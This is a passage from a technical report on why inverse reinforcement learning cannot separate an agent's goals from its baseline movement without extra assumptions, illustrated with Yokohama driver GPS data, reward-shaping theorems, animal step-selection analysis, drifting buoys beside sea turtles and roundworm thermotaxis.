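$$\ln\frac{\pi_i(y|x)}{\pi_j(y|x)} = \gamma\big(V_i - V_j\big)(y) - \ln\frac{G_i(x)}{G_j(x)}.$$

The second term is the same for every destination. So the data determine how much more one group values a place than the other does, up to a constant, for all places connected through junctions that lead to several of them. The differences in reward follow from the differences in value. But the function $h$ can still be added to every group's value at once, with the baseline adjusted to match, so the data can't identify any group's values on their own. (This analysis, too, comes from no published source.)

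Suppose a junction has one exit to the waterfront and one to the station, and that 80% of morning drivers and 60% of evening drivers choose the waterfront. With a baseline that splits drivers evenly between the exits, the waterfront is worth 1.39 more than the station to morning drivers and 0.41 more to evening drivers (in units of $\gamma V$). With a baseline that sends 80% of drivers to the waterfront, these values become 0 and −0.98, so under this baseline the morning drivers have no preference and the evening drivers prefer the station. The difference between the groups is 0.98 with either baseline.

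A goal that everyone shares is thus free to move into the baseline, and the prior has to decide how much of it does. We can calculate the split in a simple case. Suppose drivers can go from any of $n$ places directly to any other or stay put, an indifferent driver would choose evenly, and $I$ groups all have the same values. With plenty of data and fixed $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the most probable solution puts this fraction of the common values into the baseline:

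$$\frac{\alpha I}{\alpha I + \beta n \gamma^2}.$$

If $\alpha = \beta$ and $\gamma$ is close to 1, then with three groups and three starting places, half of the common goal goes into the baseline. With 27 groups and the same three places, the share is 90%. The prior penalizes the common goal once per group if it is in the values and once per starting place if it is in the baseline, so adding groups moves more of it into the baseline, even though the drivers and streets haven't changed. Estimating $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from the data changes the proportions, but the split still depends on an assumption about how large values and log probabilities tend to be, which contains no information about how an indifferent driver behaves.

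### The grid world and Minato-Mirai

Kohjima and colleagues tested the method on a simulated grid world and on real cars. In the grid world, the true baseline was uniform over vertical and horizontal moves, with blocked moves leaving the agent where it was. Each of the four reward functions had its own goal cell and a penalty of 1 for each step spent anywhere else. The researchers computed the optimal transitions for each reward function and drew training and test data from them.

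The real data were GPS traces from users of a smartphone car-navigation app, supplied by NAVITIME JAPAN. The researchers used the traces from Minato-Mirai 21, a district of Yokohama, and converted them into moves between the nodes of a simplified street network. The three groups covered 10:00 to 12:59, 14:00 to 16:59 and 17:00 to 19:59. Training used five days from the holiday period between 13 April and 1 May 2015, and testing used 2 May.

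They compared four methods: random prediction, OptV with a uniform baseline, their own method, and a version of their method that kept the baseline at its random starting value. The score was the average of $-\ln \hat\pi(y|x)$ over the test transitions, where $\hat\pi$ is the predicted probability, so lower is better.

In both settings the full method predicted better than the version with the frozen baseline. On the Yokohama data it also beat OptV, which did about as well as the frozen version. In a real street network, then, assuming that an indifferent driver takes every exit equally often was about as useful as a random guess.

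But better prediction doesn't show that the learned baseline is right, because every member of the family above predicts the same transitions and so gets the same score in training and on the test day, including the one in which no driver wants anything. A more flexible model can score higher. OptV learns one number per place for each group, while the new method also learns one per street exit, which lets it represent main roads, awkward turnings and common habits, whatever their cause. The four methods didn't include a plain table of how often drivers took each exit. Such a table contains no goals, and it would have shown how much of the improvement came from the extra numbers alone.

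In the grid world, where the correct answer is known, the estimates got closer to it as the number of observed transitions per state rose from 5 to 20. However, this test was favourable because the true baseline was uniform, and a prior that gives every $-\ln b(y|x)$ the same mean favours a uniform baseline. A simulation with a strong current, or with one goal common to all four groups, would have been a harder test.

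The researchers point out that the true parameters for Yokohama are unknown. Their map of the first group's values shows higher values near attractions, which they take as a sign that the estimates reflect drivers' behaviour. They may be right, but traffic would probably also be highest near the attractions. It is safer to use such a fit to compare times of day, since the data identify those differences regardless of the prior.

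### Reward shaping, with the dynamics known

IRL researchers have long dealt with another ambiguity, called reward shaping, which is easy to confuse with this one. It arises even when the analyst knows the dynamics perfectly. If we add a little to an agent's reward now and subtract the same amount, increased to offset discounting, at the next step, its best behaviour stays the same.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked this out for agents that choose among listed actions and gain a bonus for keeping their choices random. Up to a constant, the bonus is a control cost with the uniform reference policy as its baseline. Let $\pi(a|x)$ be the observed probability of action $a$. With the weight of the bonus set to 1, they showed that for any function $v$ whatsoever, the reward

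$$r(x,a) = \ln \pi(a|x) + v(x) - \gamma\sum_y P(y|x,a)\,v(y)$$

makes the observed behaviour optimal and has $v$ as its value function. A count explains why. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward has $nk$ numbers, but the probabilities in each state sum to 1, so behaviour supplies only $n(k-1)$. That leaves $n$ numbers free, one for each state.

Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, traces the result to economists' 2002 work on discrete choice and states that, with the transition probabilities held fixed, two rewards lead to the same behaviour exactly when they differ by a term $\Phi(x) - \gamma\sum_y P(y|x,a)\,\Phi(y)$. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions and notes one more exception, which is that behaviour can't identify rewards in situations the agent never reaches.

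The usual LMDP avoids this problem because its reward depends only on the state, while a shaping term normally depends on where the agent goes next. But the states must also be linked. Cao and colleagues call two states linked if the agent can reach both in one step from a common state, and they require chains of these links to join all the states. The boat from the beginning doesn't meet this requirement. It always moves one position up or down the river, so it alternates between odd and even positions. We can therefore raise the reward at all the odd positions, lower it at the even ones to compensate, and get the same moves.

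The two ambiguities are closely related algebraically, though this comparison comes from no published source. An LMDP agent's average gain from a step is the average of $q(x) + \ln b(y|x) - \ln\pi(y|x)$. Replacing $b$ by $b_h$ and $q$ by $q_h$ changes the sum of the first two terms by $h(x) - \gamma h(y)$, which is a shaping term. The baseline can absorb this term if $b$ is unknown, but if the analyst knows $b$, nothing can absorb it, because the reward can't depend on $y$.

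However, changing the reward by shaping does not change how an agent with no goals would move, while choosing a different member of the baseline family does. The evidence needed also differs. When the agent's actions are recorded, the analyst can estimate $P(y|x,a)$ by counting what followed each action, but cannot estimate an indifferent driver's behaviour this way because the data contain no indifferent drivers.

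One can also settle the shaping ambiguity by convention. Economists fix the payoff of one action in every state, such as replacing the engine in a well-known study of bus maintenance, and Kang stresses that this is a normalisation. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, pick the reward that solves a least-squares problem. They note that this selects one of the compatible rewards and does not remove the ambiguity. Kohjima and colleagues' priors select a baseline in the same way, so their estimate should also be read as one of those compatible with the data.

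### Watching the same agent after a change

New data can do more than a convention to identify the reward. Cao and colleagues proved that observing behavior under the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, identifies the reward up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) interprets this condition to mean that identification fails if one shaping term in the first environment and another in the second could turn the reward into the same function.

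In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) made the condition easy to check. They stack the transition probabilities of both environments into one matrix, and the reward is identifiable exactly when the matrix's rank is one less than twice the number of states. The condition held for all 100 of their randomly generated pairs of environments, and for a 100-cell grid in which the agent's moves did not go as intended with probability 0.2 in one version and 0.4 in the other. Small errors in estimated transition probabilities can change the matrix's rank, so an analyst working with estimates needs a margin of safety.

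These theorems take the baseline for granted. Suppose the agent's choices without any goal follow some habit $\rho(a|x)$ instead of being uniform. Its objective then contains $r(x,a) + \ln\rho(a|x)$, and if the habit is the same in both environments, the theorem identifies that sum. A driver who turns left twice as often as right out of habit appears to receive an extra $\ln 2 = 0.69$ for turning left. For an LMDP with unknown baselines, two environments are no better by themselves, since a zero reward and a separate baseline for each environment still fit everything. (Both points, and the example that follows, come from no published source.)

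An analyst who knows how the change affected the baseline can break the tie. Suppose 60% of the drivers at a junction take the street to a shopping centre, and then roadworks close it. Assume that indifferent drivers would spread over the remaining exits in the old proportions, that those exits keep their values, and that $\gamma$ is close to 1. If 60% of indifferent drivers would have taken the street anyway, the closure doesn't change the junction's value, and traffic further back stays the same. If only 20% would have, the other exits had a combined baseline probability of 0.8 but attracted 40% of the real drivers. The closure then halves $G$ at the junction, which lowers the junction's value by 0.69 and halves the odds that drivers further back head for it. The analyst can therefore infer the baseline probability of taking the street from how drivers who have not yet reached it react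 to the closure.

Each closure gives only one such number, so an analyst would need many closures to determine the baseline for a whole district. But a single detour is enough to refute the explanation that no driver has a goal. Rolland and colleagues point out that recordings of one agent whose surroundings change over time provide the same information as recordings of different people, as long as the agent's reward stays fixed and it adapts to the changes.

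Researchers who control the environment can choose how it changes. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) have the learning program choose the dynamics in which it next observes the expert, favouring those that would be most informative about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. This method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods to learn a reward that transferred equally well. It suits a robotics laboratory, where altering the friction or weight of an object is easy. The choice of environment matters because some environments leave a reward ambiguous that others would determine, as *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves.

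Rolland and colleagues showed that no number of environments can identify the full reward if part of the state, such as the weather, evolves independently of the agent's actions. An agent that can't influence the wind acts the same whether or not it enjoys a north wind. In their windy grid world, observing agents under four wind patterns didn't fully determine the reward, but the recovered reward still gave the right behaviour under a new pattern. An analyst may therefore be able to predict what drivers will do after the next road closure without fully identifying what they like.

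If no such change was recorded, researchers can break the tie only by restricting the baseline in advance. Ecologists do this when they assume that an animal without preferences would move the same way in every habitat.

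## Tracked wildlife, available steps and drifting buoys

A GPS collar on an elk records a position, called a fix, every few hours. An ecologist can't tell which habitat the elk prefers just by counting the fixes in each one, because an elk in the middle of a pine forest will probably still be there at the next fix whether it likes pines or not. Step-selection analysis accounts for this by comparing each observed step, the straight line between two successive fixes, with other steps the elk could have taken from the same place. If the observed steps end in meadows more often than the alternatives do, the elk probably prefers meadows. Ecologists have used the method to study how elk respond to roads and how night lighting affects cougars and deer (*How to account for behavioral states in step-selection analysis*, 2024).

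### The optimal law in ecologists' notation

Michelot, Klappstein and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding step selection analysis through numerical integration*, set out the model. For a preference that depends only on where the step ends, it is

$$\pi(y|x) = \frac{\phi(y|x)\,w(y)}{\int \phi(z|x)\,w(z)\,dz}.$$

The movement kernel $\phi$ describes how the animal would move if it neither preferred nor avoided any habitat. It usually depends on the step length and the turning angle (the change in direction since the previous step), so the state $x$ has to include the animal's last heading as well as its position. The selection function $w$ describes the animal's habitat preference. Ecologists usually write it as $w(y) = e^{\beta h(y)}$, where $h(y)$ is a habitat feature, such as grass cover, and $\beta$ is the strength of selection for it.

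This is the optimal law of the LMDP, with $\phi$ as the baseline and the integral as $G(x)$. It follows that $w(y) = e^{\gamma V(y)}$, so the logarithm of $w$ measures the value of a place, not the immediate reward for being there. A place with a higher $w$ can therefore have a lower reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ecologist estimates $w$ as 1 for scrub, 2 for a corridor and 8 for the meadow at its end, and that an indifferent animal in the corridor would go to each of the three equally often. Without discounting, the reward in the corridor is $\ln 2 - \ln(11/3) = -0.61$, which is lower than the reward of 0 in scrub with only more scrub in reach, even though the animal seeks out the corridor.

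However, the step-selection model doesn't require the animal to plan ahead. An animal that considers only the reward at the end of its next step, minus the control cost of that step, chooses with probabilities proportional to $\phi(y|x)\,e^{q(y)}$, so for this animal $\ln w$ is the reward. Both accounts fit the same tracks, but they predict different behavior if a fire destroys the meadow, because the corridor would then lose its attraction only for the animal that plans.

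### Where the available steps come from

The integral runs over every place the animal could reach, and habitat follows no formula, so ecologists approximate it with a random sample of steps. In the version that Fortin and colleagues introduced in 2005, the analyst fixes $\phi$ in advance and draws the available steps from it. An observed step to $y$ then contributes

$$\frac{w(y)}{\sum_k w(z_k)}$$

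to the likelihood, where the $z_k$ are the ends of the available steps plus $y$ itself. This is the likelihood that OptV maximises, with a sample in place of the sum over all states.

It also resembles Uchibe's classifier, except that each observed step is compared only with available steps from the same starting point, so it needs no second ratio. Michelot and colleagues warn against reading too much into the word "available", because the random points are a means of computing an integral. An analyst can also take them from a uniform distribution or a regular grid, as long as $\phi$ then appears explicitly in the formula.

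The harder problem is finding $\phi$. The usual solution was to estimate it from the lengths and turning angles of the animal's own steps, but those steps already reflect its preferences. Imagine an animal that lives in a wood and a field. A short step keeps it in the same habitat and a long step takes it to the other one. Without preferences it would take short and long steps equally often, but it prefers the wood by a factor of $w = 4$. From the wood it stays 80% of the time, and from the field it crosses to the wood 80% of the time. It therefore spends 80% of its time in the wood, and 68% of all its steps are short. An analyst who uses that 68% as the movement kernel gets a maximum-likelihood estimate of $w = 2.8$. The estimate is too low because the kernel treats part of the animal's preference for the wood as a tendency to take short steps.

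Forester, Im and Rathouz (2009), in *Accounting for animal movement in estimation of resource selection functions*, approached the problem by including a model of individual movement in the estimate of preference. They added a function of distance to the regression, which substantially reduced the bias, according to Avgar, Potts and colleagues (2015) in *Integrated step selection analysis*.

### Estimating movement and preference together

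Avgar and colleagues extended the idea so that the same regression also yields the movement kernel. Suppose that step lengths $l$ follow a gamma distribution with shape $k$ and scale $s$. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of its density is

$$(k-1)\ln l - \frac{l}{s},$$

which is a weighted sum of $\ln l$ and $l$. The analyst fits a provisional gamma distribution to the observed steps, samples the available steps from it, and enters $l$ and $\ln l$ in the regression next to the habitat variables. Their coefficients correct the provisional shape and scale for the effect of preference. The cosine of the turning angle does the same for the animal's tendency to keep going straight.

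In the wood and field, joint estimation gives the right answer. Let $r$ be the odds of a short step over a long one for an indifferent animal. The odds of staying in the wood are $rw = 4$ and the odds of crossing into it from the field are $w/r = 4$, so $w = 4$ and $r = 1$.

To test the method, Avgar and colleagues simulated an animal on a grid of 11,600 hexagonal cells that wrapped around at the edges, so it never reached a boundary. At each time step the animal stayed put or moved to one of six neighbouring cells, with probabilities proportional to $e^{\omega h(y)}$ times a movement factor. The true strength of selection $\omega$ was 1, and in uniform habitat the animal would have moved half the time. They generated 1,000 landscapes at each of five levels of patchiness, from habitat that varied at random between neighbouring cells to very large patches. From each run they kept every hundredth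 position, as a tracking collar would, which left 1,000 fixes. They sampled ten available points for each step.

They also applied an older method, resource selection analysis, which compares the places an animal used with the whole landscape and ignores how it got there. The resulting estimates of selection strength were about 1.6 in the least patchy landscapes and about 2 in the patchiest, when the true value was 1. Step-selection estimates were also too high, but by a smaller amount, and they varied much less from run to run. Including step length raised them slightly further.

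The more careful method therefore moved the estimate away from the true value. Avgar and colleagues don't regard this as bias, because $\omega$ describes single moves between cells, while the fixes are a hundred moves apart. A preference that acts a hundred times between fixes leaves a stronger pattern than one that acts once. In long-run use of space, the size of this effect depends on how far the animal can go in one move, as it did for the guppies. If a single move can take the animal to any kind of habitat, the share of time it spends in a place is proportional to $w$. If habitat hardly changes within one move, the share is proportional to $w^2$, which doubles the coefficient. Avgar and colleagues cite Barnett and Moorcroft (2008) for these two limits, and the estimates of 1.6 to 2 lie between them.

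The movement kernel benefited more from joint estimation. Animals linger in good habitat, so the observed steps were shorter than those of an animal without preferences. The corrected mean step length was higher than the observed one and only slightly below the true one. Versions of step selection without step length did not rank first in any landscape by a standard criterion that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. In the finest-grained landscapes, one widely used version of this kind falsely suggested that the animal avoided travelling through good habitat, when it tended to stop there.

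Predictive accuracy was a poor guide to which method had measured the preference best. The older method estimated a coefficient up to twice the true one but predicted the long-run use of space slightly better than step selection did, presumably because its coefficient describes long-run use. Florko (2024), in *An introduction to statistical models used to characterize species-habitat associations*, also observes that such methods can give contrasting results because they differ conceptually and mathematically.

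Avgar and colleagues also used coefficients from one kind of landscape to predict how animals would use another, mostly with good results. But their simulated animal responded only to the cells next to it, so its $w$ could not depend on what lay further away. For an animal that plans, the value of a cell would change with the landscape, so the coefficients might transfer less well.

### When habitat and movement separate

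An ecologist can estimate both $\phi$ and $w$ from one animal's track, which the proof about the Yokohama drivers seems to rule out, because $\phi$ is restricted. Suppose two steps start from the same place and are both 200 metres long, but one turns 30° left into a wood and the other 30° right into a field. If $\phi$ depends only on length and turning angle, and the animal turns left as readily as right, both steps have the same baseline probability. That probability cancels, so the ratio of their observed probabilities is $w(\text{wood})/w(\text{field})$ whatever the shape of $\phi$. With many such pairs, the analyst can work out $w$, and then $\phi$ from the part of the pattern that $w$ doesn't explain. A habitat preference could be attributed to the baseline only if $\phi$ depended on the habitat at the end of the step, which is excluded in this model.

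There are no such pairs for the wood and field, because every step from a given habitat to the other has the same length. Joint estimation worked there only because $r$ was the same in both habitats. If $r$ can differ between them, the two equations become $r_{\text{wood}}\,w = 4$ and $w/r_{\text{field}} = 4$, with three unknowns. An animal with no preference then fits perfectly if undergrowth slows it in the wood and open ground speeds it up in the field.

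On a real map, letting the speed depend on where a step starts does no such harm. Avgar and colleagues simulated tracks of a million positions in which both the shape and the scale of the step lengths changed with the habitat at the start, and their method recovered all the parameters without bias, with or without a preference. Precision improved little beyond about 400 positions. Even in fairly large samples, estimates of some movement parameters could be wrong by up to 1,000%.

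A problem arises when the ease of a step depends on conditions along the way or at its end. Deep snow may slow an animal down or deter it, and Avgar and colleagues allow the same variable to enter both $\phi$ and $w$. They assume that its effect on $\phi$ comes from the mechanics of movement rather than from where the animal wants to be, and the analyst has to decide which features to treat this way. An animal may also travel farther downhill than uphill. A kernel that ignores direction treats the two as equally easy, so the animal appears to prefer low ground.

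A fence causes a worse error when it separates an animal from the clover in its pasture. The kernel makes steps across the fence as likely as steps of equal length along it, but the animal never crosses, so it appears to dislike clover. *Animal movement constraints improve resource selection inference* (Brost, Hooten and colleagues, 2015) includes barriers among the difficulties in analysing tracking data. An analyst with a good map can easily correct this error by setting $\phi$ to zero across the fence.

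The interval between location fixes can change whether an animal appears to avoid roads or select them. Thurfjell, Ciuti and Boyce (2014) describe a hypothetical mammal in *Applications of step-selection functions in ecology and conservation*. Its steps never cross a road when fixes are taken every 15 or 30 minutes, so the analysis would probably show that it avoids roads. If the fixes are 45 or 60 minutes apart, some steps do cross, and the same animal may seem to select roads.

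More recent tests have looked at flaws in the tracking data. In simulations with noisy positions, *Inferring resource selection and utilization distributions* (2026) compares a two-step method with a model that handles noise, movement and selection together. The two-step method consistently underestimated the strength of selection and overestimated the movement parameters. Its bias was severe even when the noise was low, while the joint model's bias grew more gradually. Missing fixes had little effect on either method. But *Methods for implementing integrated step-selection functions with incomplete data* (2024) found that filling the gaps with positions from an overly simple movement model biased the estimates of both the preference and the kernel, whereas the other methods tested still gave sound estimates of preference. The filled-in positions are partly draws from the analyst's own baseline,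 so it isn't surprising that they hide what the animal was selecting.

Other work relaxes the model itself. *Analyzing animal movement using deep learning* (2026) notes that interactions between $\phi$ and $w$ are hard to include in the integrated method, and offers a neural network that makes this easier. The network may well describe movement better, but the preference was identifiable because $\phi$ was restricted. If a network can make the ease of a step depend freely on the habitat where it ends, no amount of tracking data will separate ease from preference.

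### Buckets beside turtles

A current violates the restriction everywhere. An analyst who leaves the current out of the baseline mistakes drift for a preference, as with the drifting boat. For example, if the current runs east and the sea gets warmer in that direction, the animal appears to prefer warm water.

At sea, researchers can measure this part of the baseline by releasing something that can't swim. Nathan Putman of NOAA Fisheries, the US fisheries agency, and Kate Mansfield of the University of Central Florida did this for young sea turtles. Biologists call the turtles' first years at sea the "lost years" because they so rarely see the animals, and had widely assumed that they drift. According to NOAA Fisheries' *Ocean Myth Busted* (2015), Mansfield fitted satellite tags to 24 green turtles and 20 Kemp's ridleys caught in the Gulf of Mexico, and released weighted surface buoys next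 to them. Each release included two buoys, and some of the buoys were five-gallon buckets with trackers, according to Science News' *Tiny sea turtles are swimmers, not drifters*. The tags stayed on for two or three months at most.

The turtles' paths differed significantly from those of the drifters, and within days the gap reached as much as 125 miles (about 200 kilometres). *Ocean myth busted* (2015), a copy of the announcement on Phys.org, reports this maximum for one turtle and its drifter. The green turtles headed east and the Kemp's ridleys north, with median speeds of 0.168 and 0.155 metres per second respectively.

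Swimming at these speeds can't by itself explain the largest gap. A green turtle swimming in a straight line at 0.168 metres per second covers 14.5 kilometres a day, and would need two weeks to get 200 kilometres from its bucket. Currents must have caused much of the separation. A turtle that swims a short way can enter a different current, which then carries it off. Mansfield similarly said that even a little swimming can make a huge difference to where the animals end up. The gap is therefore good evidence that a turtle doesn't just drift like a bucket, but a poor measure of how hard it swims. Two buckets released together will also drift apart, so the turtle's distance from its bucket is best compared with the distance between two buckets.

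Without the buoys, an analyst's conclusion would depend on the assumption used in their place. A hypothetical turtle swims west at 0.16 metres per second in a current running east at 0.30, so its tag shows it moving east at 0.14. The table gives the movement that each baseline leaves unexplained, for the turtle and for a bucket beside it.

| Assumed baseline | Turtle's unexplained movement (m/s) | Bucket's unexplained movement (m/s) |
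|---|---|---|
| Still water | 0.14 east | 0.30 east |
| Turtles drift, so the turtle's track is the current | 0 | 0.16 east |
| The current, from the bucket | 0.16 west | 0 |

Ignoring the current gets the direction of the turtle's effort wrong. Assuming that the turtle drifts removes the effort, much as assuming indifferent drivers did in Yokohama. An analyst can check any baseline at sea by running the same analysis on the bucket, as in the last column. If the analysis infers a destination for the bucket, the baseline is wrong.

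Putman and Mansfield used a test of this sort. They reasoned that if currents explained the turtles' movements, turtles and drifters should have similar swimming speeds, meaning the speed left after subtracting the estimated current. The drifters were buckets, which don't swim, so any speed they had left must have come from wind, waves or errors in the estimate. Putman and Mansfield found that the turtles were faster than the drifters by this measure.

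That comparison still assumes that wind and waves push a bucket and a turtle equally, and they may not. A bucket that floats high catches more wind than a turtle lying low in the water, and a turtle can dive below the fastest surface water. The buoys were carefully weighted, which should reduce the first problem but not the second. In a wind of 10 metres per second, a drifter that picked up just 1% more of the wind's speed than a turtle would produce a false difference of 0.1 metres per second, more than half the turtles' median speed. But this kind of error should push both species the same way, and they went in different directions. That is hard to explain without swimming, unless the two species were released in different weather or water.

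Even a better buoy would measure the baseline at the turtle's position only while the two are close together. Once they separate, the turtle is in water that the buoy never sampled, and the analyst needs an ocean model to estimate where drifting would have taken it. Putman and Mansfield used both observed and modelled currents. With both, an analyst can check the model against the buoys, since errors in the model would otherwise be mistaken for swimming.

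A larger sample gave a similar result. *New insights on sea turtle behaviour* (2025) reports on 114 juvenile turtles, including 79 green turtles and 26 Kemp's ridleys, tracked from the Gulf of Mexico between 2011 and 2022. Their movements also differed from those of surface drifters, and many of the turtles moved back and forth between the open ocean and waters less than 200 metres deep. The place and dates suggest that the two samples may overlap, so this may not be a fully independent test.

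Neither study infers a reward function. Both establish that the observed dynamics differ from the baseline, and in which direction. NOAA Fisheries adds that in nearly every case the swimming seemed to help the turtles reach or stay in favourable habitat. This judgement relies on what biologists already consider favourable.

Inferring value from swimming would require one more measurement, the variance that the sea adds to a turtle's position per unit of time. In the control law for the particle, an agent pushes with $u = \sigma^2 V'(x)$, so the slope of the value is the swimming velocity divided by that variance. (Applying this law to turtles is this report's own step.) If drifting objects scatter around the mean current with a variance of 100 square kilometres per day, a turtle swimming 14.5 kilometres a day implies a value that rises by 0.145 nats per kilometre. With a variance of 400,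 the same swimming implies 0.036. Releasing two buckets at a time can give a rough estimate of the variance, but the estimate is probably too low, since buckets that start side by side are carried by the same eddies for a while.

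## Worms on a temperature gradient and a baseline of inertia

A dummy worm released beside a real one would lie still, so it could not serve as a baseline the way buckets released beside turtles did. Yamaguchi and colleagues therefore wrote a formula for how a worm would move if it ignored temperature. They studied *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long that remembers the temperature at which it was living. On a gradient, it seeks that temperature if it had food there and avoids it if it starved there.

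### The plates, the states and the formula

The researchers kept worms at 20°C, put 80 to 150 of them at the centre of a 14-by-10-centimetre agar plate without food, and tracked them for 60 minutes. Each plate had a temperature gradient of 14 to 20°C, 17 to 23°C or 20 to 26°C. Fed worms gathered near 20°C on all three gradients.

Yamaguchi and colleagues described a worm's state by two quantities it can sense, the temperature $T$ and its rate of change $dT$, rather than by its position on the plate, which it doesn't know. They had found earlier that a pair of sensory neurons called AFD responds to the rate of change. A worm crawling straight up a gradient of 0.5°C per centimetre warms by only 0.01°C per second, according to *Persistent thermal input controls steering behavior in Caenorhabditis elegans* (Ikeda, Matsumoto and Izquierdo, 2021). Yamaguchi and colleagues used a gradient of about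 0.45°C per centimetre, so a worm starting at 17°C would need more than five minutes of straight crawling to reach 20°C.

The baseline assumes that a worm keeps going as it was, with some noise. Writing $d$ for $dT$ and $\Delta t$ for the time step,

$$b(T',d'\,|\,T,d) = N(T';\;T + d\,\Delta t,\;\sigma_T)\; N(d';\;d,\;\sigma_{dT}),$$

where $N(z; m, \sigma)$ is a normal distribution of $z$ with mean $m$ and noise width $\sigma$. A worm that is warming by 0.005°C per second will, on average, still be warming by 0.005°C per second at the next step.

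Yamaguchi and colleagues describe this as inertia. The term is loose, because a one-millimetre worm on agar has too little mass to coast and stops almost as soon as it stops pushing. It keeps going straight because its nervous system keeps it crawling. "No control" can therefore only mean crawling without guidance from temperature, and the nervous system also makes an unguided worm turn.

The paper adds that the baseline distribution can be arbitrary and need not be normal. Like Uchibe's similar remark, this is true of the algorithm, but the interpretation of its result depends on the baseline chosen. Here, the choice of mean matters more than the choice of a normal distribution.

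The researchers estimated the values using OptV with an added penalty on differences in value between neighbouring states. On simulated data, the penalty cut the error in the recovered behaviour by 88.1%.

### Five groups of worms

The results are maps of $e^{V}$, which Yamaguchi and colleagues call desirability, with temperature on one axis and its rate of change, $dT$, on the other. In fed worms the map peaks at 20°C and $dT = 0$, and two bands cross it. One is diagonal because the worms favour warming below 20°C and cooling above it, a pattern called directed migration in the paper. The other band lies along $dT = 0$ at all temperatures. The researchers call this isothermal migration, a preference for crawling along lines of constant temperature.

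They repeated the analysis on starved worms and on three genetically altered strains, each of which lacked one type of sensory neuron.

| Worms | Where they went | Diagonal band | Band at $dT = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fed, normal | To 20°C | Yes | Yes |
| Fed, without ASI neurons | To 20°C | Yes | Yes |
| Fed, without AWC neurons | To 20°C | Yes | Yes |
| Fed, without AFD neurons | To the cold | No | No |
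| Starved, normal | Away from 20°C, mostly to the cold | No | Yes |

In starved worms, desirability was lower at 20°C than at nearby temperatures. The paper concludes that fed worms use both the temperature and its rate of change to reach their goal, while starved worms use only the temperature to escape.

The first half of that conclusion rests partly on a comparison with a simpler model whose state was temperature alone. The two-dimensional model predicted unseen transitions significantly better (p = 0.0002). However, adding $dT$ to the state also lets the baseline account for inertia. An indifferent worm that is warming now will probably still be warming a moment later, so including $dT$ should improve temperature predictions whether or not the worm senses the change. A stricter test would keep the inertia baseline in both models and remove $dT$ only from the value function. The diagonal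 band is better evidence, because an indifferent worm has no reason to favour warming on one side of 20°C and cooling on the other.

### Ordinary turning as a false goal

The band at $dT = 0$ is less secure. A worm that crawls up the gradient and then turns at random will probably end up climbing less steeply, so its $dT$ tends to drift back towards zero. The baseline leaves that drift out, and OptV has to explain it by the value function. (The calculations below come from no published source.)

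Suppose that in an indifferent worm $d'$ is normally distributed around $\rho d$, with $\rho$ a little below 1 and variance $s^2$. The analyst assumes a mean of $d$ and a variance of $\sigma^2$. A value function $V(d) = -c\,d^2/2$ tilts the assumed baseline into a normal distribution with

$$\text{mean } \frac{d}{1 + c\sigma^2} \quad\text{and variance}\quad \frac{\sigma^2}{1 + c\sigma^2}.$$

These equal the true mean and variance if $\sigma^2 = s^2/\rho$ and $c = (1-\rho)/s^2$. The fit is then perfect, and a worm with no goal appears to want a constant temperature. In the long run $d$ has a variance of $S^2 = s^2/(1-\rho^2)$, and in these units the false value is

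$$V(d) = -\frac{1}{2(1+\rho)}\left(\frac{d}{S}\right)^2.$$

With $\rho = 0.9$, a constant temperature appears 2.9 times as desirable as one changing at a rate of $2S$.

The required $\sigma^2$ is slightly larger than the true noise variance, and the researchers' tuning procedure could select it. They divided the data into nine parts and predicted each part with a model fitted to the other eight. They then chose the two noise widths and the strength of the smoothing penalty that gave the best predictions on average. But the procedure scores the baseline and the value function together, and every transition in the data came from a worm that may have been pursuing a goal. For the indifferent worm above, the noise width that makes the false goal fit exactly gets the best score.

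Tuning the mean as well wouldn't help. Suppose the true $\rho$ is still 0.9, and the analyst assumes that $d'$ has a mean of $\rho' d$ and picks the best variance for each $\rho'$.

| Assumed $\rho'$ | Best assumed variance (in units of $S^2$) | $V(2S) - V(0)$ | What the indifferent worm seems to want |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.211 | −1.05 | A constant temperature |
| 0.9 | 0.190 | 0 | Nothing |
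| 0.8 | 0.169 | 1.32 | A rapidly changing temperature |

All three rows predict exactly the same transitions, so no amount of held-out data can distinguish them. Predictive tuning can rule out a width that is far too narrow or too wide for the assumed mean, and it can guard against overfitting, but it can't establish how an indifferent worm would move.

This false preference depends on $dT$ often being near zero, which not every pattern of turning produces. A worm that crawled at constant speed, in every direction equally often, would spend two thirds of its time with $dT$ above half its maximum size, because headings near straight up or down the gradient all give nearly the maximum rate. With short steps and a random-walk baseline, value is half the logarithm of how often the animal is in a state, as it was for the guppies, so this worm would falsely appear to prefer steady warming or cooling.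 Real worms slow down, pause and reverse, which adds time near $dT = 0$. Yamaguchi and colleagues note that $dT$ is zero during a sharp turn because the worm stops.

They also point out that their map differs from a map of how often worms were in each state, so the fit didn't just reproduce the visit counts. This is expected, because their baseline changes $T$ according to $dT$ and so isn't a plain random walk. But a map can differ from the visit counts and still contain a band produced by turning.

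### Shuffled temperature records

To test whether chance could produce such results, Yamaguchi and colleagues made 1,000 artificial sets of temperature records, called surrogates, to represent worms that wander without a strategy. They ran the whole analysis on each set and added up the desirability inside each of the two bands. In both bands, the real worms' total was higher than every surrogate total (p < 0.001).

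*Improved surrogate data for nonlinearity tests* (Schreiber and Schmitz, 1996) introduced the shuffling method. The method starts from a random shuffle of the recorded values and alternates between two corrections. The first gives the series the original's power spectrum, which fixes its autocorrelation, meaning how strongly each value resembles those shortly before and after it. The second replaces each corrected value with the original value of the same rank. After several rounds, the surrogate series has exactly the original's values and almost exactly its autocorrelation.

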